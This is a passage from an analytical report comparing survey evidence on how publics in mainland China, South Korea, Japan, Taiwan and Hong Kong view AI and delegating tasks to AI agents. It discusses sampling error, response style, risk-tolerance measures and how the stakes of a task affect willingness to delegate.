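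South Korea's exposure to AI doesn't explain the fear very well. Seoul Shinmun's *AI가 바꿀 일자리, 한국은 3개 중 1개…34개국 중 꼴찌권* (2026) reports that generative AI could affect 34.2% of South Korean jobs, which ranks the country 33rd among 34 OECD members. The newspaper attributes this to the large share of manufacturing and repetitive work, and adds that low exposure also leaves less room for AI to raise productivity. South Koreans could still be right to worry. The estimate leaves out robots, which a factory worker might well have in mind when a pollster asks about AI. It also counts existing jobs, while graduates care about job openings, many of them in the offices where AI is most useful.

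*From Labor Scarcity to AI Society* (Zhuang, 2026) describes East Asian policymakers, by contrast, as treating AI as a workforce strategy because their populations are ageing and their workforces are shrinking. Labour shortages may make people in Japan less anxious about jobs, and Japan is not among the seven countries that АПН lists as the most pessimistic about them. But South Korea is also ageing quickly, and its people are at the top of that list. Shortages in one field, such as care work, do little to reassure people trained for another, such as banking.

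More checks before an agent pays would not help that person either, so the South Korean figures are weak evidence that people want such checks.

### Chance and habits of answering

Some of the gap between countries could be due to chance. Ipsos gives a margin of error of 5.0 percentage points for its South Korean sample and 3.5 points for its larger Japanese one. The margin on the difference between two independent samples is the square root of the sum of the squared margins:

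√(5.0² + 3.5²) = √37.25 ≈ 6.1 points

Adding the two margins would give 8.5 points, which is too cautious, because both samples are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions. South Korea leads Japan by 27 points on excitement, over four times the margin of error for the difference between them. The nine-point gap in nervousness also exceeds that margin, but by less. If the Chinese margin was also 3.5 points, China's nine-point lead over South Korea on excitement is large enough too. This test accounts only for chance, and it is valid only if the online panel members can be treated as a random sample and people in each country use the answer options in the same way.

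The five publics may not differ in their view of AI, because differences in their survey answers could reflect response style, which is a habit of answering in a certain way whatever the question, such as agreeing readily or choosing the middle option. One quick check is to average a country's agreement with two opposed statements. A respondent who agrees with almost anything will say that AI makes her both excited and nervous, which raises the average. The table applies this check to the Asia-Pacific countries for which Ipsos gives both figures.

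| Country | Excited (%) | Nervous (%) | Average of the two | Excited minus nervous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 83 | 40 | 62 | 43 |
| South Korea | 74 | 40 | 57 | 34 |
| Japan | 47 | 31 | 39 | 16 |
| India | 79 | 63 | 71 | 16 |
| Thailand | 77 | 61 | 69 | 16 |
| Malaysia | 71 | 53 | 62 | 18 |
| Singapore | 61 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| New Zealand | 40 | 65 | 53 | −25 |
| Australia | 36 | 67 | 52 | −31 |

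China's average is unremarkable and matches Malaysia's. Japan's is 13 points below the next lowest. Japan also had some of the lowest levels of agreement on every statement in a wider set of eight from Ipsos's 2025 results, charted in Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026). Their subjects include understanding AI, trusting it and feeling nervous about it.

How much this matters depends on how the habit works. If it adds or removes the same number of points from every answer, subtracting nervousness from excitement cancels it out. South Korea's lead over Japan then shrinks from 27 points to 18, and China's from 36 to 27. On this measure Japan is level with India and Thailand, which are not usually thought of as cool towards AI. If the habit instead shrinks every answer by the same proportion, the ratio of excited to nervous people is a better measure. That ratio is about 2.1 in China, 1.9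 in South Korea and 1.5 in Japan. Japan is last of the three on either measure, but it looks much less unusual than it does on excitement alone.

These corrections could also go too far, because excitement and nervousness are not true opposites. A low average might mean that many people in Japan don't feel much about AI either way. That would fit the Japanese government's complaint in 2025 that the public did not yet actively use AI. Over half of people in Japan told Pew in 2026 that they had heard or read a lot about AI, so the reason can't be that they haven't heard of it, but they may have had no occasion to use it or be hurt by it.

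Pew's question avoids the problem of easy agreement because it has no statement to agree with. South Koreans were more likely than people in Japan to tell Ipsos that AI made them nervous. But when Pew asked people to weigh their feelings, South Korea had the smallest share of mainly concerned people of any country surveyed, including Japan. Japan's low score for nervousness is therefore poor evidence that its public is relaxed about AI.

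Pew's format also has a weakness, because it offers a middle answer. Chen, Lee and Stevenson, in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (1995), found that Japanese and Taiwanese high-school students chose the middle of a scale more often than American and Canadian students. Some of the South Koreans and Japanese who told Pew they were "equally" concerned and excited may have answered out of the same habit. If so, both publics have more definite opinions than the results suggest, and no one can tell from the data which way those opinions lean.

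A pollster could separate habits in answering surveys from indifference to AI by describing the same fictional person to everyone, such as a shopkeeper who tries every new AI tool and tells her friends about it. Respondents would rate her excitement on the scale they use for themselves. If people in Japan rated her lower than people in South Korea did, they would be using the scale differently, and the pollster could adjust their answers about themselves. If both groups gave her the same rating, Japan's low scores would be much more likely to reflect a real lack of excitement.

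### Who answers in China, and how frankly

Ipsos's Chinese respondents are more urban and more educated than the country as a whole, which probably makes the results too favourable to AI. Pew's 2025 survey did not include China, but Poushter and colleagues report that in about half of the countries it covered, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. In many of them, people who spent less time online were also more likely to be mainly concerned.

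A rough calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose the panel represents 60% of Chinese adults, of whom 83% are excited. If 60% of everyone else was excited too, the national figure would be:

(0.6 × 83) + (0.4 × 60) ≈ 74%

That is the same as South Korea's. Even if nobody outside the 60% of adults the panel represents was excited, China's national figure would still be about 50%, slightly above Japan's 47%. Sampling bias could therefore easily account for China's lead over South Korea, but is unlikely to account for all of its lead over Japan. The 60% is a guess, though, and a lower share would weaken the conclusion about Japan.

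Respondents may also engage in preference falsification, which means giving a safe answer instead of their real opinion. The Chinese government strongly promotes AI, so respondents there who doubt that their answers are anonymous might think it wiser to sound enthusiastic.

Researchers use list experiments to estimate how common this is. They randomly split respondents into two groups. One group sees a list of, say, three harmless statements, and each person reports only how many they agree with. The other group sees the same list plus a sensitive statement. No one reveals which statements they agree with, so an honest answer is safer. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second averages 2.6, the difference of 0.6 implies that about 60% agree with the sensitive statement. Researchers can then compare that figure with the share who agree when asked directly.

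Carter, Carter and Schick used this method in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). More than 90% of respondents expressed support for the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly, compared with between 50% and 70% in the list experiments. An earlier paper by Robinson and Tannenberg, *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019), used a web survey with four list experiments on support for the government. Direct questions showed support 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points higher than the lists did. Their survey is more like Ipsos's because people in both answered online, without an interviewer.

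The method is imprecise because the harmless statements add noise. With 500 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error is about 10 points, compared with about 3 points for asking all 1,000 directly. Some people may also count carelessly. But the four similar gaps in Robinson and Tannenberg's survey would be hard to explain by chance.

Both teams asked about the regime, and people probably hide their opinions about AI less, because saying that a chatbot makes you nervous is much less dangerous than saying that you oppose the party. Ipsos's figures suggest this too, since 40% of its Chinese respondents admitted to being nervous, the same share as in South Korea, where people can criticise the government's technology policy without much fear. The angry reaction in 2018 to Robin Li's remark about privacy also suggests that people in China feel able to complain about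 technology companies.

Even if the effect were just as large for AI, taking 25 points off the Chinese figure would leave 58% excited, well below South Korea but still above Japan. Bringing China close to Japan would also require the correction for sampling. If 58% of the people the panel represents were excited, and 40% of everyone else, the national figure would be about 51%. That is possible, but it relies on pessimistic assumptions about both problems and leaves Japan's reluctance to agree with survey statements uncorrected. A list experiment about AI itself, with "AI makes me nervous" or "the government is promoting AI too fast" as the sensitive statement, would measure the effect better than borrowing a number from research on the party. Pollsters might need the same method in Hong Kong, where people may have become more careful about what they tell strangers since the national security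 law of 2020.

### Whether there is an East Asian public

The difference in job fears looks real. South Koreans worry much more about employment than most publics, by a margin too wide to be due to chance. People's tendency to agree with survey statements probably doesn't explain it, because Pew let them choose between more jobs, fewer jobs and little change. The domestic survey by the Korea Information Society Development Institute, which asked different questions, also found widespread fear of inequality.

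South Koreans appear to be more favourable towards AI overall than people in Japan. Ipsos and Pew both found this, although they asked different questions and recruited respondents in different ways. The size of the difference is much less certain, and 27 points is probably too high. People in mainland China are probably also more favourable than people in Japan. The evidence doesn't establish that they are more favourable than South Koreans, because sampling bias or a modest amount of caution could account for their nine-point lead. There isn't enough comparable evidence to rank Taiwan or Hong Kong.

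Even with these reservations, the three publics that Ipsos surveyed differ widely in their attitudes to AI. The gap in excitement between China and Japan is 36 points, about three-quarters of the 47-point gap between the highest and lowest countries in the table, which range from India to New Zealand. On excitement, China is closer to India and Thailand than to Japan. Income may be part of the reason, since TechSpot reports that fears about AI and jobs are more common in richer countries. But it can't be the whole explanation, because South Korea is rich and its people are both excited about AI and afraid for their jobs.

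In all three, however, more people told Ipsos they were excited than nervous about AI, which was not true of Australia or New Zealand. Japanese and South Korean views are also more alike on specific uses of AI. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports on a 29-country survey from 2024 in which both publics were consistently more comfortable than average with driverless cars and robotic surgery. People without strong feelings about AI in general may still be happy to ride in a driverless car.

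General attitudes to AI are of limited help in choosing among the three views of what these publics will accept. If the convenience view is right, the publics should become more alike as they gain experience with AI. But Ipsos finds that attitudes have changed little since a jump between 2022 and 2023, although AI has since become much more capable and widespread. The state-led view fits China, where officials promote AI and the public reports great enthusiasm. It fits Japan less well so far, although the government's campaign to get people using AI is too recent for a fair test. Testing the assurance view would require data on how protected people feel, which these surveys did not collect.

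Attitudes differ far more within each country than between countries. Bautista and colleagues found that only 5 to 7% of the variation lay between countries. Suppose the figure is 6%, attitudes follow a bell curve, and one person is drawn at random from each of two countries, one a standard deviation more favourable than the average country and the other a standard deviation less favourable. The person from the more favourable country would have the more favourable attitude about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if both people came from the same country. A ministry in Tokyo that adopted or rejected Seoul's rules because of national character would be relying on a difference that is a weak guide to how any particular user feels.

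## Whether risk tolerance explains the differences

People often attribute the gap between China and Japan to national character, saying that the Chinese embrace AI because they take risks and the Japanese hold back because they avoid them. Risk tolerance is the willingness to accept a chance of loss for a chance of gain. For this explanation to work, people in Japan would have to be much less tolerant of risk than people in China or South Korea, and more risk-tolerant people would have to be noticeably keener on AI.

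### A lottery or a sure sum

The best data on risk tolerance come from the Global Preferences Survey, which Gallup ran in 76 countries in 2012. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes the method. Respondents rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. They also made five choices between a sure sum of money and a draw with equal chances of a fixed prize and nothing. The sure sum went up each time they chose the draw and down each time they chose the money.

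Suppose a woman in Osaka answers these questions. In the original euro version the prize is €300, so the draw is worth €150 on average. (Respondents saw amounts in their own currency, scaled to household incomes.) Her choices might run as follows:

| Question | Sure sum offered | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €160 | Sure sum |
| 2 | €80 | Draw |
| 3 | €120 | Sure sum |
| 4 | €100 | Draw |
| 5 | €110 | Sure sum |

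She would rather have the draw than a guaranteed €100, but she would take a guaranteed €110 instead, so she values the draw at between €100 and €110. Someone indifferent to risk would value it at €150, so she gives up about €45, on average, to avoid the gamble. This puts her 11th on a scale from 1 (most cautious) to 32.

The researchers then convert both answers into standard deviations from the world average and combine them, with a weight of 0.473 on the choices and 0.527 on the self-rating. If her choices were 0.3 below average and her self-rating 0.4 above, she would score:

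(0.473 × −0.3) + (0.527 × 0.4) ≈ 0.07

She would count as slightly more tolerant of risk than the average person in the world, although she is cautious with money.

These questions are unusually well tested. Falk and colleagues tried a large set of candidates on 409 German students and kept those that best predicted what the students did when real money was at stake. But the weights also come from those students and may not suit a pensioner in Busan. In the self-rating, the woman in Osaka may also be comparing herself with her neighbours, a problem the choices avoid by fixing the odds and the amounts. However, the Global Preferences Survey team notes that questions about money may predict financial decisions better than other kinds of decisions. The choices may therefore better predict whether she would let an agent pay for a hotel than whether she would give it her passport number.

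### What the survey found in East Asia

Falk and colleagues surveyed probability samples of 2,574 people in mainland China and 1,000 each in Japan and South Korea, but did not cover Hong Kong or Taiwan. The 13 countries of South and East Asia averaged 0.10 standard deviations below the world mean for risk-taking, almost the same as Western Europe (0.11 below). The United States, Canada and Australia together averaged 0.15 above the mean, and sub-Saharan Africa averaged 0.34 above.

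An average that combines Japan with India and Indonesia can't show whether the Japanese are more cautious than the Chinese. But it is some evidence against the idea that risk tolerance makes a public relaxed about AI. Australia belongs to one of the more risk-tolerant groups, yet its people are far more nervous about AI than those of any East Asian country in the Ipsos survey.

Country averages also leave out most of the variation in risk-taking. Falk and colleagues found that only 9% of it lay between countries. Part of the rest is noise, since people answer somewhat differently when they take the same test twice. If noise made up 40% of all the variation, removing it would raise the share between countries to 15% (0.09 ÷ 0.6), and most of the variation would still be between people in the same country.

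### Hofstede's index

Many business writers use a different index, the uncertainty avoidance index of the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. It is meant to measure how threatened people in a culture feel by ambiguous or unknown situations. Hofstede built it from surveys of IBM employees in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Japan scores 92, South Korea 85, Taiwan 69, mainland China 30 and Hong Kong 29. The IBM surveys did not include the mainland, so its score is a later estimate.

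According to Falk and colleagues, the index is based on four questions about how often people feel nervous or tense, how good their health is, whether a manager needs precise answers to subordinates' questions, and whether employees should ever break a company's rules. None mentions money, odds or technology. Someone who refuses every gamble could therefore raise or lower their country's score, depending on their health, their nerves and their views about work.

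Hofstede's samples are also a problem because IBM's staff in Tokyo around 1970 were not typical of Japan even then, and most have since retired. The management scholar Brendan McSweeney argued in 2002 that employees of one company cannot represent a nation. Hofstede also insisted that avoiding uncertainty is different from avoiding risk. In his view, someone might drive too fast on a familiar road, where she thinks she knows the danger, but refuse to try a new kind of software.

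Falk and colleagues compared the uncertainty avoidance index with their own measure of willingness to take risks in 62 countries and found a rank correlation of −0.38. Countries that score high for uncertainty avoidance therefore tend to be less willing to take risks. But this correlation accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the countries' ranks, so the index could easily be a poor guide to any one country.

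Japan was the least nervous about AI of all 32 countries that Ipsos polled, and China and South Korea were level with each other. If Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance index predicted nervousness about AI, Japan would be the most nervous of the three, with South Korea close behind and China far below. In the nine Asia-Pacific countries compared earlier, the correlation between the index and nervousness is about −0.5, when the index should lead us to expect a positive one. Nine countries are too few to establish a negative relationship, but they offer no support for a positive one. Singapore has the lowest uncertainty avoidance score in the world, yet well over half of its people told Ipsos that AI made them nervous.

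People in Japan may be reluctant to agree with any survey statement, which would hide their nervousness. Subtracting nervousness from excitement allows for this habit and puts the three countries in the order the index predicts, with China the most favourable and Japan the least. But three countries would fall into that order by chance one time in six, and the distances between them don't match the index. Hofstede's scores put South Korea close to Japan and far from China, whereas on AI it is closer to China. Across all nine countries, the correlation between the index and this corrected measure is close to zero.

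### Money, family and perceived risk

The psychologists Elke Weber and Christopher Hsee found in the late 1990s that national stereotypes about risk could be badly wrong. They asked people in China, the United States, Germany and Poland how much they would pay for various risky investments. The Chinese respondents offered more than the Americans, but they also judged the same investments to be less risky, which explained most of the difference. The two groups were about equally willing to take a risk when they saw it as the same size.

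In further work, Hsee and Weber found that Chinese respondents were more willing than Americans to take risks with investments, but not with medical or academic decisions. Both groups had expected the Americans to take more risks. Hsee and Weber's explanation, known as the cushion hypothesis, is that people in China could count on relatives and friends to help them after a financial loss, so a bad investment would do them less harm. Relatives and friends couldn't protect them in the same way from the results of a risky academic decision, such as a failed exam.

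Later evidence only partly supports this picture. The Global Preferences Survey found a higher average risk tolerance in the United States, Canada and Australia than in Asia, which is evidence against it, although the survey mixes financial choices with a general self-rating and its Asian average covers many countries besides China. The sociologist Lawrence Hong had also reported in 1978 that Americans were more likely than Taiwanese to recommend an insecure job with great prospects over a safe but unremarkable one, even though family support should have cushioned the Taiwanese against that risk as well.

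Some of the conflict may come from the methods. *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences* (Becker, Borner and colleagues, 2026) compared the main international datasets and found broadly similar patterns across countries, but some systematic differences between measurement methods. *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a summary of their work, adds that countries' rankings are very stable as long as the samples are representative. Rankings based on small groups of students or investors deserve less confidence.

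The cushion hypothesis is useful for thinking about agents even if it is wrong about China. Suppose the woman in Taipei knows that her card company will refund any wrongful payment. As the assurance view would predict, she may let the agent book her trip to Seoul because she has less to lose, even though she is as cautious as before. A pollster who saw only her booking might call her a risk-taker. High use of agents in a society is therefore poor evidence that its people are bold.

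Weber and Hsee's distinction between tolerating a risk and failing to see one also matters for AI. Two travellers who don't mind risk at all can still make different choices about an agent that saves each of them time worth NT$300 a trip. If one expects the agent to lose her NT$30,000 on one trip in 1,000, her expected loss averages NT$30 a trip, so she will use it. If the other expects the same loss on one trip in 50, the average is NT$600 a trip, so she won't.

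People in East Asia expected unusually little harm from AI before chatbots became popular. In 2019 the World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, asked people whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Only 11% in East Asia expected mostly harm (9% in mainland China), compared with 47% in North America. People who expect no harm don't need to tolerate it, so these answers can't show that East Asians are willing to take risks with AI. The poll is also old, and it asked about AI's effect on a whole country, not on a person who gives an agent their credit card.

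### Within a country and between countries

Risk tolerance probably helps explain why some people in Seoul try an agent sooner than others. *Risk Preferences and Immigration Attitudes* found a similar pattern in a 2008 survey of China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, where people who liked taking risks were more likely to be positive about immigration. Immigration and AI both bring changes whose benefits and harms are hard to foresee, so the same trait might affect attitudes to both. But people can form a view on immigration without doing anything, while using an agent exposes them to a possible loss.

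Risk tolerance differs modestly between groups within each country. Falk and colleagues found that women were less willing than men to take risks in all three East Asian countries in their survey, by 0.21 standard deviations in China, 0.23 in Japan and 0.33 in South Korea. Even in South Korea, where the gap was largest, a randomly chosen man would be more willing to take risks than a randomly chosen woman only about 59% of the time. A company that used gender to guess who wanted an extra check before payment would often be wrong.

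Age plays a larger part in the differences. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Risk Taking Across the Life Span* describes an analysis of the World Values Survey in which people in many cultures took fewer risks as they grew older, though the pattern also depended on local living conditions. That would help explain why people under 35 are the most excited about AI, but not why they are also the most nervous. Japan's population is one of the oldest in the world, so some of what looks like a cautious national character may just be the effect of age.

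A link that holds between people within a country can disappear or reverse between countries. *The Cultural Geography of Choice* reports that richer people tend to be more willing to take risks than their poorer compatriots, yet people in richer countries are often less willing on average. Japan's higher income therefore doesn't mean that its people are more willing to take risks than India's. Similarly, proof that risk-takers in Osaka like agents would not show that having fewer risk-takers is why Osaka has fewer users than Shenzhen.

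The size of the gap is a further problem. In the Ipsos survey, excitement about AI was 27 points higher in South Korea than in Japan. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the two averages are about 0.7 standard deviations apart. Suppose that within each country the correlation between risk tolerance and excitement is 0.2, about as strong as the one Falk and colleagues found between risk-taking and patience. For risk tolerance alone to produce the gap, South Koreans would have to be more tolerant than people in Japan by:

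0.72 ÷ 0.2 = 3.6 standard deviations

The averages of all 76 countries in the Global Preferences Survey lie within about two standard deviations of one another. The 27-point gap is probably overstated because of how people in Japan answer surveys, but even a 10-point gap would require a difference in risk tolerance of about 1.3 standard deviations. A country's average is typically only 0.3 from the world mean. The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and a much stronger correlation would make the explanation more plausible. National caution could also work indirectly, for instance if cautious voters chose governments that were slow to approve new technology, but then law and politics would explain the differences, rather than individual users' willingness to take risks.

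A general taste for risk also can't explain why the same person welcomes one use of AI and rejects another. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found that attitudes depended heavily on what the AI was for. People tended to support it where it seemed to help a human expert, as in medical diagnosis, and were more sceptical where it seemed to replace human judgement or threaten their rights. Someone whose risk tolerance is measured once, with a lottery question, may accept an AI system's help in reading her X-ray but refuse to let one watch her street.

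## Which tasks people would hand to an agent

People who like AI in general may still refuse to let an agent handle their savings. A ministry setting limits on agents therefore needs to know how people feel about particular tasks. Willingness to delegate usually falls as the stakes rise, but it falls at different points in mainland China, South Korea and Japan. In Hong Kong, it falls sharply once the agent would make the final decision as well as do the work.

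### From restaurant orders to job applications

In its 2026 survey, Ipsos asked people whether they would be comfortable with AI mainly handling particular tasks. The table shows the percentage who were comfortable with three of these tasks, with the drop from the figure for restaurant orders in brackets.

| Task | Mainland China | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant orders | 89 | 72 | 68 |
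| Personal finances | 79 (−10) | 64 (−8) | 44 (−24) |
| Screening job applicants | 76 (−13) | 48 (−24) | 46 (−22) |

South Koreans respond like people in China when the task involves money and like people in Japan when it involves hiring. In both China and South Korea, 89 people were comfortable with an agent handling personal finances for every 100 who were comfortable with one handling restaurant orders. In Japan, the figure was 65. For job applicants, it was 85 in China, 67 in South Korea and 68 in Japan.

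Comparing tasks within one country avoids much of the problem of response style, because someone who seldom agrees with survey statements should be about equally reluctant on each task. Japan trailed South Korea by 20 points on personal finances, but by only four on restaurant orders and two on hiring, and those two smaller gaps could be due to chance. People in Japan therefore probably do particularly object to AI managing their money.

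Chance is also unlikely to explain why comfort fell by 24 points in Japan and only eight in South Korea. If each person's answers about the two tasks were unrelated, the margin of error on that 16-point difference would be:

√(5.0² + 5.0² + 3.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 8.6 points

The true margin is probably smaller, since people who are comfortable with one task tend to be comfortable with another.

The reason for Japan's objection is less clear. People there still use cash more than people in China or South Korea, so letting AI manage their money would be a bigger change, whereas diners in all three countries already order from touchscreens or their phones. If this explains the objection, the gap should narrow with experience, as the convenience view predicts. Under the assurance view, the gap comes from a fear of losses that nobody will refund. These results can't distinguish between the two explanations,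 because the question didn't mention any protection against loss.

China's small falls are also hard to interpret. They could mean that people there set fewer limits on AI, or that some respondents thought it wise to sound positive about AI and so answered favourably about every task. Ipsos's urban, educated sample may also make the falls smaller, since such people are more used to managing money on a phone.

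### Who bears the mistake

When AI mishandles someone's finances, the user loses money, but when it wrongly rejects a job applicant, the harm falls on someone who didn't choose the system. Hiring therefore differs from ordering lunch in more than its stakes. The role a respondent imagines also matters. A manager in Busan might be glad to avoid reading 200 applications, but might answer differently if she thinks of her son who is looking for work. Many South Koreans already fear losing jobs to AI, which may explain why their comfort falls so much further for hiring than for money.

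*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisors, distinguishes tasks by whether the outcome bears on the participant's identity and, separately, by whether it affects other people. Its six tasks include apologising to someone, choosing a charity, screening job candidates and moderating online content. The study builds on earlier evidence that people are reluctant to leave morally serious decisions about others to a machine. Other research, reviewed in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, found that people rely less on algorithms for tasks they consider subjective. It also found that people resist medical AI partly because they fear it will overlook their particular circumstances, a fear that job applicants could easily share.

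This reluctance isn't universal. In a field experiment at a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba, Bing Bai and colleagues found that workers who received their tasks from an algorithm considered the process fairer than workers who received them from a person. People may prefer a machine if they suspect that a human boss has favourites, which might help explain why 76% of Ipsos's Chinese respondents were comfortable with AI screening job applicants. But assigning a warehouse task has much smaller consequences than rejecting a job applicant.

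### Why the agent surveys disagree

Ipsos asked people how comfortable they were with AI, while the companies that surveyed people about agents asked whether they used agents or were willing to. Their totals range from 6% to over 70%, mostly because they counted different things.

| Company | What people reported | Where | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumsub | Using agents at least weekly, mainly for help such as answers and summaries | Mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan together | Over 70 |
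| Mastercard | Using an AI assistant at least weekly | Taiwan | Nearly 70 |
| Sumsub | Having delegated actions to an agent in early 2026 | Mainland China | 37 |
| Sumsub | The same | Taiwan | 20 |
| Sumsub | The same | Hong Kong | 15 |
| EY | Having used AI that acts without human intervention in the past six months | Eight "pioneer" markets, including mainland China, Hong Kong and South Korea | 24 |
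| EY | The same | Seven "lagging" markets, including Japan | 11 |
| Accenture | Being willing to let an agent start and complete purchases | Hong Kong | 6 |

EY's question covers the widest range of actions. Across all 23 markets, EY found that 16% of people had used autonomous AI. It also found that 10% had bought products through an agent, 11% had let AI refill a shopping cart and pay, 11% had let it carry out banking tasks, and 9% had used a self-driving vehicle or taxi. These four figures add up to 41%, so if the 16% is everyone who had done at least one of the four, the average user had done about 2.6 of them. Autonomous AI may therefore have a small group of enthusiastic users, or the survey may have attracted people who select every option. Some respondents may also have counted automatic repeat orders, which don't need an agent.

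EY's main report shows Japan as a bubble on a chart, without a number. The best clue is the 11% average for the markets that EY calls lagging, a group made up of Japan, Canada, Sweden, Finland, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. In Canada, EY (2026) found that 13% used autonomous AI. EY gave each market equal weight, so the other six must average:

((7 × 11) − 13) ÷ 6 ≈ 10.7%

Roughly one in ten is thus a reasonable guess for Japan, although its own figure could be several points higher or lower.

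The 24% for the pioneer markets is also imprecise for South Korea and Hong Kong, because it includes India, Brazil, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It is probably too high for South Korea. The Asia Business Daily's *EY Korea* (2026) reports that the 1,000 South Koreans in the survey were among the world's most active AI users but lacked experience with autonomous AI.

Sumsub's question is closer to the ordinary meaning of delegation. Sumsub describes the 37% in mainland China as people who had let AI take "real-world actions" on their behalf. That wording should work better than asking whether someone "uses an agent", since only 42% of people in mainland China and 45% in Hong Kong could identify an agent when Blackbox showed them real examples. Blackbox's Jonathan Smetherham points out that some people mistake ordinary assistants for agents, while others use agents without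 knowing it.

Taiwan's five-point lead over Hong Kong could be due to chance, but the mainland's lead over both is too large for that. Sumsub suggests that people on the mainland already shop, message and pay inside the same few apps, so using an agent there feels like a smaller step. This explanation is close to the state-led view, in which people delegate the tasks their platforms make available.

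In Hong Kong, Sumsub found that 15% of people had used an agent for some action, which could be moving a meeting. Accenture found that 6% would be willing to let an agent decide to buy something and pay for it without asking. Both figures can be right because the surveys covered different tasks.

### Whether 70% of people in Taiwan use agents every week

Focus Taiwan, the English service of Taiwan's Central News Agency, reported that Mastercard's survey found about 70% of people in Taiwan use AI agents every week. The agency's Chinese report, 中央社's *調查：近7成民眾每週用1次AI 57%願授權當購物管家* (2026), uses the term AI助理 ("AI assistant"). So does 卡優新聞網's *7成國人每週用AI助理 辦信用卡考量AI回饋* (2026), a report from a Taiwanese credit-card news site. ChatGPT and Gemini, the tools that people used most, can perform some tasks as agents, but someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a week would also count towards the 70%.

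Few of these people could have been paying through agents. 卡優新聞網's *AI代理交易最後一哩路 Visa台灣大支付一大步* (2026) reports that Mastercard and the bank DBS completed their first agent payment in Taiwan in March 2026, for an airport transfer. On 16 June, six days after Mastercard's survey ended, Visa and the phone company Taiwan Mobile agreed to run a pilot in an online shop. Many shoppers were asking AI to compare prices, but they still had to place the order themselves on the shop's website. People could have been using agents for other things, such as email or software, but there is no sign that 70% of them were.

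Sumsub's results are also evidence against the claim. Its weekly figure was similar, but people mainly used what Sumsub called agents to ask questions, generate or summarise text and plan purchases or trips. The two surveys therefore agree fairly well when both count assistants.

Even Mastercard's 70% figure for assistants is too high for Taiwan as a whole, because its sample excluded people over 65, who make up a little under a quarter of adults there. If none of them used an AI assistant weekly, the share among all adults would be about 54% (0.77 × 70). The real figure is probably between 54% and 70%. A more accurate headline would have been that about 70% of people aged 18 to 65 who answer online surveys in Taiwan use an AI assistant every week. Perhaps one person in five has let one act for them.

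### Handing over the work but keeping the decision

An agent can search 40 hotels and fill in the forms while the traveller still picks the hotel and approves the payment. Survey questions about whether people would "let an agent book a hotel" combine these steps, so people who would hand over the searching and form-filling but not the decisions may answer yes or no.

Marketing-Interactive reports that in Accenture's results for Hong Kong, 80% of respondents would let an agent negotiate deals, resolve complaints, reorder products or renew subscriptions under their full oversight. A smaller group, 36%, would let it make the final choice of what to buy within limits they had set, but would approve the payment themselves. Only 6% would let it start and complete purchases alone. If the 36% includes that 6%, about five in six of those who would let an agent choose would still insist on approving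 the payment.

The fall from 36% to 6% is better evidence of how much people value making the decision themselves than the fall from 80% to 36%, because it compares two questions about buying. In the fall from 80% to 36%, the task changes too. Renewing a subscription repeats a choice the customer has already made, whereas a new purchase might be for a laptop.

Support declines much more gradually in Taiwan. According to 卡優新聞網, nearly 80% wanted AI to compare prices across shopping sites, and 75% wanted it to combine discount codes and find the cheapest deal. About 61% would use it to arrange travel. Focus Taiwan reports that 57% would let an agent search for products within their preferences and budget, then buy after they confirmed. Support may decline less in Taiwan because the user keeps the final decision in each case. 中央社's headline leaves out the confirmation and describes the 57% as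 willing to authorise AI as a "shopping butler", which makes them sound much more willing to give up control than they said they were.

Taiwan's answers about particular purchases have a further catch. Focus Taiwan reports that 65% would let an agent compare prices and pay for everyday goods, 46% would let it book accommodation and 42% would let it book flights. Mastercard put this question only to people who already used AI and were willing to authorise purchases. If they were the same 57%, the shares of the whole sample would be much lower:

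- Everyday goods: 0.65 × 57 ≈ 37%
- Accommodation: 0.46 × 57 ≈ 26%
- Flights: 0.42 × 57 ≈ 24%

The order of the tasks still fits the idea that people are more careful when a mistake would do more harm. If an agent orders the wrong shampoo, the buyer loses a few dollars, but booking the wrong flight could ruin a trip to Seoul.

People in mainland China have delegated actions to agents more than twice as often as people in Hong Kong, but Sumsub found that similar shares wanted to review and approve an agent's actions beforehand (73% on the mainland and 78% in Hong Kong, a difference that could be due to chance). The mainland's higher use of agents therefore seems to reflect more willingness or opportunity to hand over work, rather than much less interest in approving an agent's actions. But among self-described early adopters in the three places, 59% trusted agents to operate without human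 review. Using agents may have made them more relaxed, as the convenience view predicts, or they may have been more trusting to begin with.

### When stakes do not explain the answer

EY asked people in all 23 markets whether they would prefer AI to act autonomously, assist them, or not be involved in various situations. The results, which aren't specific to East Asia, show that the stakes only partly explain people's preferences.

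| Situation | AI acts autonomously (%) | AI assists (%) | Would not use AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redeeming discounts or loyalty offers | 36 | 45 | 18 |
| Home security | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Online shopping for household items | 19 | 46 | 36 |
| Financial investment decisions | 14 | 53 | 33 |

As expected, the share of people who wanted AI to act autonomously was 22 points lower for investments than for discounts, but two-thirds of people still wanted AI to be involved in investments in some way. Someone who rejects an autonomous investment agent may be happy to let AI read company reports.

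More people would let a home security system lock the doors and call the police on its own than would let AI do their household shopping, even though a mistake by the security system can cause a good deal of trouble. They may accept this because a break-in can require a response before the owner has time to approve one. Household shopping is seldom urgent, and an agent may save little effort for someone who buys the same brands every week. This supports the convenience view, which predicts that people stop delegating when an agent no longer saves them effort.

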